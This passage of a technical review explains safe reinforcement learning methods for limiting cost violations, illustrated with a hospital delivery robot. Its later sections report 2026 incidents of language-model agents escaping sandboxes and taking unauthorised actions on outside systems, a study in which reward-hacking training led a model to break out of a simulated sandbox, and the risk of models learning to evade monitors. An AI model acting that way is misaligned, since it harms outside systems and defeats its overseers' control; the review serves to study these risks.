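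The split prevents the error that made the best of 50 checkpoints look safe. If the algorithm tested two candidates on the same data and could accept either, the chance of a mistake could be as high as 2δ. Repeating the whole procedure also raises the chance of a mistake. The original paper gave 2δ as the maximum after k repetitions, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ, or 1 if that is smaller. At δ = 0.05, the maximum reaches 1 after 20 rounds of improvement, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

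Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute the limit. The first makes no assumptions about the shape of the data. In 100,000 trials on artificial data with a heavy tail, it made no errors, although the permitted rate was 5 per cent, so it was much stricter than it had to be. The other two, Student's t-test and a resampling method called the bootstrap, need less data but rely on approximations that can let the error rate exceed δ. The researchers call algorithms that rely on such approximations "semi-safe".

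In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019) extended the test to any undesirable behaviour that a user can measure. They call algorithms that keep this guarantee Seldonian. One example adjusts the insulin dose that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal. A standard algorithm often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward already penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian version never proposed such doses in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with one to five months of data. The patients were simulated, so here too the "real" records came from a program.

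Researchers have since adapted these tests to cost limits and tried to make them less wasteful. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses a t-test to compute an upper limit on expected cost before it releases a policy. Cho and colleagues (2024) argue in *CSPI-MT* that existing tests may be too weak to recognise good policies, so engineers return to the baseline too often. Their method can test several candidates without raising the total error. But *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) still divides its data into one part for choosing a policy and another for testing it.

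Policies that differ greatly from the baseline remain hard to approve. In an experiment with a simulated car that has to climb a hill, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found that a test based on importance weighting could not accept such policies. Adding a learned model of the environment reduced the random error and allowed larger improvements.

### How Dejavu approves a simulated policy

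In a preprint dated November 2026, Tangri and Calliess apply this kind of test to policies trained in simulation. Their method, Dejavu, uses only records of the baseline policy in the deployment environment. It works as follows:

1. The engineers train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline, with a penalty for moving too far from it. Then they freeze the candidate.
2. They collect real episodes with the baseline. For each one they add up the costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t and by an importance weight for the actions up to that step. They cap the weight at ρ_max, which is about 2.7 in the experiments.
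3. From these weighted costs they calculate an upper limit on the candidate's expected cost. If it is at or below d, they promote the candidate, which becomes the new baseline.
4. If it is above d, they collect more episodes and check again. They refuse the candidate when it reaches a data budget, or earlier if it seems unlikely to pass.
5. After a promotion they start a new collection of episodes. After a refusal they keep the old one and use it for the next candidate.

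Checking repeatedly would spoil an ordinary test, because an unsafe candidate would get many chances to have a lucky average. Dejavu avoids this with a calculation modelled on gambling. Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. After each episode the stake is multiplied by

1 + λ · (m − Y)

where Y is the episode's weighted cost as a fraction of the largest possible value, m is the limit on the same scale, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the episode. If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, the stake does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α, however long the betting goes on, is then at most α, by a result called Ville's inequality. The candidate passes when the stake gets there. (Dejavu also allows for costs after the recorded part of an episode, which matters only for tasks that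 continue beyond it.)

The stake can grow slowly. In the hospital, the weighted cost of a 100-step round can reach about 272, so the limit of 4 is only 1.5 per cent of the scale. Because Dejavu caps the size of bets, even a round with no hazard step raises the stake by less than 1 per cent. At α = 0.019, the level of Dejavu's first test, passing takes at least 535 such rounds. The policy with an expected cost of 3.6 needs at least 5,300 rounds of baseline data on average, according to a lower bound that Tangri and Calliess prove. Testing that policy directly took about 1,070 rounds for a good chance of passing, at a somewhat weaker level of confidence, but would have exposed patients to an untested robot.

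### One error allowance for all future tests

A hospital that keeps improving its robot will run many tests, and their error probabilities add up. Dejavu therefore limits the total probability of ever promoting an unsafe policy, to 0.075 in the experiments. It allows a further 0.025 for the chance that the first baseline was unsafe. If the assumptions hold, the probability that all the policies Dejavu deploys are safe is at least 0.9.

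Each baseline policy brings a new share of the allowance, and the shares shrink so that their sum never exceeds the total. Dejavu divides each share among all the tests that might take place under that baseline. When a test promotes its candidate, its part of the allowance passes to the next test. This is valid whether or not the candidate is safe. If it is safe, the test has made no mistake and its part of the allowance is still available. If it is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later tests cannot make it fail again.

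| Test | Permitted error α | Stake needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 0.019 | 53 |
| Second test, after a refusal | 0.009 | 107 |
| Second test, after a promotion | 0.027 | 37 |

The engineers have to fix the levels before the data come in. They also may not use the current baseline's records, or the results of tests on those records, to train or choose the next candidate. An engineer who adjusted the simulator to match the records after seeing a candidate fail would break this rule, even if the adjustment was sensible.

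The simulator's quality does not affect the guarantee. A poor simulator produces candidates that are unsafe in reality, which Dejavu will probably reject, or candidates so close to the limit that they need a lot of data.

### Dejavu in three simulated environments

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu with 20 random seeds on each of the three tasks they also used for SPiDR, the method that penalises disagreement between simulators. HalfCheetahVelocity is a two-legged runner with a speed limit, PointGoal is a navigation task with 16 hazard regions, and IcyLake is a small grid with slippery tiles. A second version of each simulator, with different physics, stood in for the real environment. For example, the "real" runner had motors 10 to 30 per cent stronger than the simulated one, which makes it easier to exceed the speed limit.

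The comparison included HCPI, SPiDR and CPO, which learned directly in the "real" environment. The data column gives the average number of "real" steps per seed, in millions, for each task in the order above.

| Method | "Real" steps | Safety of deployed policies | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 10; 10; 1 | Often over the limit | Highest |
| HCPI | 9.86; 9.86; 0.98 | Safe | Barely above the start |
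| SPiDR | None, apart from trials for tuning | Safe | Below Dejavu |
| Dejavu | 9.57; 8.65; 0.80 | Within its error allowance | Highest of the safe methods |

HCPI performed poorly, which fits its reputation for needing a lot of data. It used a fifth of each batch of "real" episodes to propose a candidate by a single CPO step, whereas Dejavu trained each of its candidates on 4.1 million simulated steps and kept the "real" data for testing. The result therefore reflects the methods' overall setups more than the quality of their tests. Dejavu achieved higher reward than SPiDR, but it needed a great many "real" steps to do so. The initial policy took some of those steps before it had passed any test, and policies that had passed a test took the rest.

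Twenty seeds per task are too few to confirm that the chance of deploying an unsafe policy is at most 10 per cent. Even if none of a task's 20 runs had deployed one, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on that chance would be about 14 per cent.

A more serious problem is the cap on the weights. The proof assumes that no weight ever reaches it, because capping can only lower the estimated cost. That assumption did not hold in the experiments. Without a cap, the weights average exactly 1, but after capping they averaged 0.98 in IcyLake, 0.92 in PointGoal and 0.80 in HalfCheetahVelocity. Tangri and Calliess bound how much capping can lower the estimate. If the average were 0.80 at every step of the runner's task, the bound would be 20, four times the limit of 5. The true error was probably much smaller, since the deployed policies were acceptable in separate test episodes, but the evidence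 that the runner is safe then comes from those episodes and not from the theorem. A real hospital could not run such episodes without exposing patients to the policy it was checking.

The theorem also requires independent episodes under fixed conditions. A hospital can break both requirements, because its corridors are busier in winter and a trolley left by the lifts in one round may still be there in the next. Tangri and Calliess leave changing conditions and systems that run without resets to future work, and say the main limitation is the amount of data needed.

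Finally, Dejavu limits only the expected cost. Suppose the candidate spends one entire round in 10,000 stuck in front of the emergency lifts. This adds 0.01 to its expected cost, far too little to affect the result. If the baseline gets stuck equally rarely, 5,300 rounds of its records will more likely than not contain no such case.

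## When violations during training cause real harm

The results of tests before deployment apply only while the policy stays frozen. If the hospital robot keeps updating its policy in the real corridors, each update produces an untested policy, and the robot's hazard steps block real lifts.

### Learning that continues on the real floor

Engineers have a good reason to let the robot keep learning, since real experience corrects the simulator's errors. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, studied this for a robot arm that had learned in simulation. They point out that penalising unsafe behaviour ensures safety only once training has converged, and a robot can do harm at any step before that. Because they assumed that some violations were unavoidable, they limited the damage instead. If p is the share of steps on which the robot breaks its safety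 rule, and d_max is the most damage that a violation can do, then

expected damage ≤ p · d_max

Held and colleagues assume that d_max is proportional to the torque (turning force) that the motors may apply. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm measures p, adds the most that p could rise at the next update, and sets

torque limit = D / (p + possible rise)

where D is the damage limit. A clumsy robot may therefore work, but only gently. The possible rise has one part for the change of policy and one for the change of torque limit. For the first part, the algorithm assumes that every action the update makes more likely is unsafe. With the settings from the experiments, this adds about 13 percentage points to p.

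The same rule could limit the delivery robot's speed. Suppose D is 0.2, on a scale where a violation at 1 metre per second causes damage of 1. If we add only the 13 percentage points for the policy update to the violation rate, a robot that commits violations on half of its steps may drive at about 0.3 metres per second. Once that rate falls to 5 per cent, it may drive at 1.1 metres per second.

In simulated tests with a much lighter arm than the one used for training, the method kept expected damage below its limit, while a fixed, high torque limit led to heavy damage in the early updates. When the method left out either part of the predicted rise, expected damage exceeded its limit. Held and colleagues then had a real arm swirl a cup of almonds. With the method, the arm spilled an average of 7.8 almonds in about eight minutes, compared with 18.2 without torque limits.

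The method should start with a torque limit below D, so that the expected damage is acceptable even if every step is unsafe. On the real arm, friction forced the researchers to start with a limit of 1.8, above the D of 1.3, so the expected damage was initially acceptable only if the arm broke the rule on at most 72 per cent of its steps. Limiting damage this way also works only for harm that grows with force, which excludes cases like blocking the emergency lifts, where a slow robot does as much harm as a fast one.

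### SOOPER: a cautious policy to fall back on

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keep the ordinary cost limit in force during every real episode. Their method, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), needs a cautious policy to start from, which engineers can train in simulation with a method such as SPiDR. Learning in the real environment then works as follows:

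1. A second, more ambitious policy proposes an action. The algorithm adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes this action and follows the cautious policy afterwards.
2. If the sum is below the limit d, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy chooses one.
3. After the episode, the algorithm uses the new data to improve a learned model of the environment. The model consists of several neural networks, and their disagreement shows where it is uncertain.
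4. The algorithm trains the ambitious policy inside this model, with a bonus for visiting uncertain places. A simulated episode ends when the check in step 1 would fail, and the policy then receives a low estimate of what the cautious policy would still have earned.

Suppose the delivery robot may spend at most 4 steps in the hazard zone, has already spent 2, and is about to cut a corner. The model predicts 1 more hazard step, with a margin of 1.5 for uncertainty. Ignoring discounting, the total is 4.5, which exceeds the limit, so the cautious policy takes over. After more rounds near that corner, the margin falls to 0.5 and the total to 3.5, so the robot may go ahead. Violations inside the learned model cause no real harm, so the robot can practise the corner there any number of times.

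Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every real episode. Strong violation regret, which totals the violations without letting safer episodes offset them, is then zero. A second theorem bounds the reward lost over N episodes by √N times a factor that measures how much the agent can still learn about its environment. If that factor grows slowly enough, the robot approaches the best safe policy. Some earlier methods guaranteed a good policy at the end but could perform arbitrarily badly while exploring, which could leave a hospital without its medicine deliveries while the robot learned.

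The proof assumes that the dynamics and costs are smooth and that the learned model's uncertainty estimates cover the true dynamics. It also requires the cautious policy to meet the limit in every environment the engineers consider possible. As with robust methods, the guarantee would no longer hold if the engineers overlooked a condition such as a waxed floor.

The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the physics changed between the first and second phases of training. They reported the largest cost at any point in the second phase, a stricter measure than the average, and SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks. They also let a remote-controlled race car learn on a real track with three obstacles. In five runs, the car ended with about twice the reward of its cautious policy and stayed within the limit throughout. The theorem's guarantees don't cover the neural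 networks used in these tests, so the measured costs are better evidence of safety than the theorem.

When learning continues after transfer, the cost regret over the real-world episodes measures real harm. If the real-world phase is short, the worst episode is also worth reporting, because an average could hide a single very bad one.

### Safety at whatever moment training stops

A hospital could also keep all training in the simulator and load the newest policy onto its robots every night. Any policy in the sequence may then be at work the next day. If the hospital picks up a policy at a random moment, strong violation regret measures its risk, as for a policy drawn once from the mixture. If the hospital wants protection at every possible moment, it needs the worst case:

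largest violation = maximum of J_c(π_k) − d over all k

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by a group at Caltech, presents an algorithm that aims to keep this maximum close to zero. Write V for the policy's expected cost minus the limit, so that V is negative for a policy with room to spare. Each update moves the network's parameters in a direction ξ. The algorithm chooses the ξ closest to the direction that improves the reward fastest, among those that satisfy

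α · V + (gradient of V) · ξ + (β/2) · |ξ|² ≤ 0

The first two terms let the cost rise by only a fraction of the gap between its current value and its limit. The third leaves a margin because the cost may rise faster than its gradient predicts.

If the delivery robot has an expected cost of 2.4 and the share is a tenth, the next policy's expected cost can be at most 2.56, and the one after that at most 2.70. The cost approaches the limit of 4 without crossing it, whereas the Lagrangian method would overshoot it. If the starting policy is unsafe, the excess shrinks by at least a tenth per update, so a cost of 6 falls to at most 5.8 after one update and 5.62 after two.

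With exact costs and small enough steps, every policy after a safe one is also safe. In practice, the algorithm estimates costs and gradients from N episodes per update. The Caltech researchers prove that, from a safe start, the violation then stays below a bound that depends on the bias of the estimates and on a sampling error that shrinks as N grows. This holds over K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the risk of a bad estimate at one update. If δ is 1 in 100,000, that minimum probability is 95 per cent over 5,000 updates and falls to zero over 100,000.

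The algorithm was used to train a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its posture, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. In the squatting task, it produced violations in fewer training episodes than CPO or PPO-Lagrangian did. Plain PPO with a safety penalty did about as well when the penalty was set to the right value, but that value varied a great deal between tasks. The finished policies worked on the real robots without further training.

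The researchers acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions. They used fewer episodes per update than it requires, took steps that were too large, and had no tight bound on the bias of their estimates. For a network with 100,000 parameters, gradient estimates between −1 and 1, a sampling error of 0.1 and the δ above, the formula requires about 500 million episodes per update. The researchers also describe the guarantee as loose compared with the safety they observed. Their training curves are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

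All the training was in simulation, so even a perfect guarantee for every policy would not have closed the sim-to-real gap. A simpler option is for the hospital to install the last checkpoint that passed a fresh test. It needs every policy to be safe only if it cannot wait for a checkpoint to pass.

### Training environments with real effects

A simulated collision is harmless because nothing the robot does in the simulator can move a real trolley. But language-model agents that learn to use tools run real programs on real computers, and their developers rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the effects.

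In 2026, such agents acted on outside systems several times, mostly during evaluations. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox during an evaluation and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a third party mistakenly left internet access open. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. None of these events would appear in a total of costs during training, but they show that testing an agent in supposed isolation can cause harm.

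In the September event, an OpenAI model reached the live internet during training through a configuration error, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the agent had queried a public chatbot and that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Neither account mentions any damage, so the event is evidence that isolation can fail during training, but not that training has caused serious harm.

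The developers had already tightened their training before this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the July evaluation, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that a coming model might reach the highest level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, although its incidents had all occurred in evaluations. Both companies run training and evaluation in sandboxes, so a weakness in one setting is a good reason to check the other.

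In September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they combine training that doesn't reward misbehaviour, containment, and live monitoring that can pause a run before it does harm. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

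OpenAI goes further in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, saying it now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training than later, because it is less certain during training that a model will behave as intended, but it warns against relying on sandboxes alone. The delivery robot's engineers could assume that training was harmless, whereas OpenAI treats this as something to establish with evidence and keep checking.

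Anthropic's investigation also supports the earlier finding that rewarding violations can affect a model's later behaviour. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In later tests, where another model simulated the results of every action, the trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic hypothesises that flaws in its training environments contributed to the real incidents, but it does not regard cheating as the only cause. If this is right, training can lead to real harm even if the model never escapes its sandbox during training.

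Monitoring can also affect what a model learns. When Anthropic adapted its evaluation monitor for training, it changed the design to avoid rewarding the model for evading the monitor. If a blocked action also lowers the reward, the model may learn to avoid detection, and recorded violations would fall while the danger remained.

When agents trained in a sandbox can affect things outside it, counting rule violations inside the sandbox helps developers find flawed environments but doesn't measure harm to others. To measure that harm, developers need to record the actions that have effects outside the sandbox. A single such action could be serious, so the chance that at least one occurs matters more than their average frequency.

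### Why sublinear regret is a poor standard for severe harm

Suppose the cost is 1 for an episode with a serious accident and 0 otherwise, and the limit is zero. Strong violation regret is then the expected number of episodes with a serious accident. If it grows as √K over K episodes, accidents become rarer as training continues, but the expected total still grows without bound.

| Standard | What it permits in 10,000 episodes | What it permits in 1,000,000 episodes |
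|---|---|---|
| Strong violation regret of at most √K, with a limit of zero | 100 expected accidents | 1,000 expected accidents |
| No violation regret, with a limit of 1 accident per 1,000 episodes | 10 expected accidents | 1,000 expected accidents |
| Probability of any accident in the whole run at most 5 per cent | No accident, with 95 per cent probability | No accident, with 95 per cent probability |

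The falling average in the first row may be good enough if hazard steps merely delay a nurse. But if collisions could kill a patient, choosing a longer run would mean justifying hundreds of additional accidents on the grounds that they happen less often.

The second row shows why even zero violation regret can be too weak. SOOPER, for example, guarantees that the expected cost stays within a limit in each episode, but this does not rule out accidents within that limit. To bring the probability of any accident in 10,000 episodes below 5 per cent, engineers could set the limit to 0.05/10,000, or 1 in 200,000 per episode. Showing that an accident probability is below p takes about 3/p episodes without an accident, so demonstrating that a single frozen policy is this safe would take about 600,000 episodes.

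Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the probability that any policy in a training run exceeds its cost limit. Their method, CAP, learns a model of the environment and adds a penalty to the predicted cost of actions that the agent has seldom tried. With probability at least 1 − δ, all policies from K episodes of training are within the limit. The proof divides δ among the episodes and adds up the risks, and the penalty grows only with the square root of a logarithm of K. For 1,000 states, five actions and a δ of 5 per cent, covering 1,000 policies instead of one raises the penalty by about 24 per cent, and covering a million raises it by 44 per cent.

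However, the penalty starts out very large. In this example, the agent has to try an action about 2,500 times in a state before the penalty falls below the largest possible modelling error. Ma and colleagues note that with such penalties there may be no policy that meets the limit. For practical use, they scale the penalty down, then raise it when the measured cost exceeds the limit and lower it when the cost is below the limit. This version led to fewer violations than earlier methods, but it raises the penalty only after the cost has exceeded the limit.

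Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, limit the probability of an unsafe episode directly, because a limit on expected cost does not do so for every kind of harm. They start from a base policy and test it to find an upper bound ε on its probability of failure. The new policy may then make any action at most α times as likely as the base policy does. Over T steps, this can make any particular sequence of events at most α^T times as likely, so

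probability that the new policy fails in an episode ≤ ε · α^T

The bound applies to every policy that stays within the ratio, during training and afterwards, as long as the environment stays the same. If the base policy has completed 10,000 episodes without a failure, ε is about 0.0003 at 95 per cent confidence. With α = 1.01 and 100 steps, the new policy's bound is 0.0008. With α = 1.1, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, so Cloete and colleagues recommend it for tasks with short episodes.

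A bound on the risk in each episode also gives a weaker guarantee for a whole run, because the risks add up. If the bound is 0.0008 per episode, the total risk over 1,000 training episodes can be up to about 80 per cent. To keep the total risk fixed, engineers have to give each episode a smaller share of it, as Dejavu does with its tests, or end the run earlier.

Measuring only the probability of an accident gives a bruised ankle the same weight as a death. Among training runs with the same 5 per cent risk, the hospital should prefer one in which the robot moves slowly enough to do little damage. The bound of Held and colleagues accounts for this difference by multiplying the probability of a violation by the damage that violation could do. When the possible harms differ greatly in severity, a hospital would want to limit both the total probability of an accident and the expected damage.

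Developers of tool-using agents have no theorem of this kind for their systems. They can estimate how often several protections will fail together by multiplying their failure rates, but only if the failures are independent. If an agent escaped its sandbox in 1 of 10,000 episodes and the monitor missed 1 escape in 100, an undetected escape would occur once per million episodes on average. A run of a million episodes would then have a 63 per cent chance of at least one. If the same flaw disabled both protections, undetected escapes could be 100 times as frequent.
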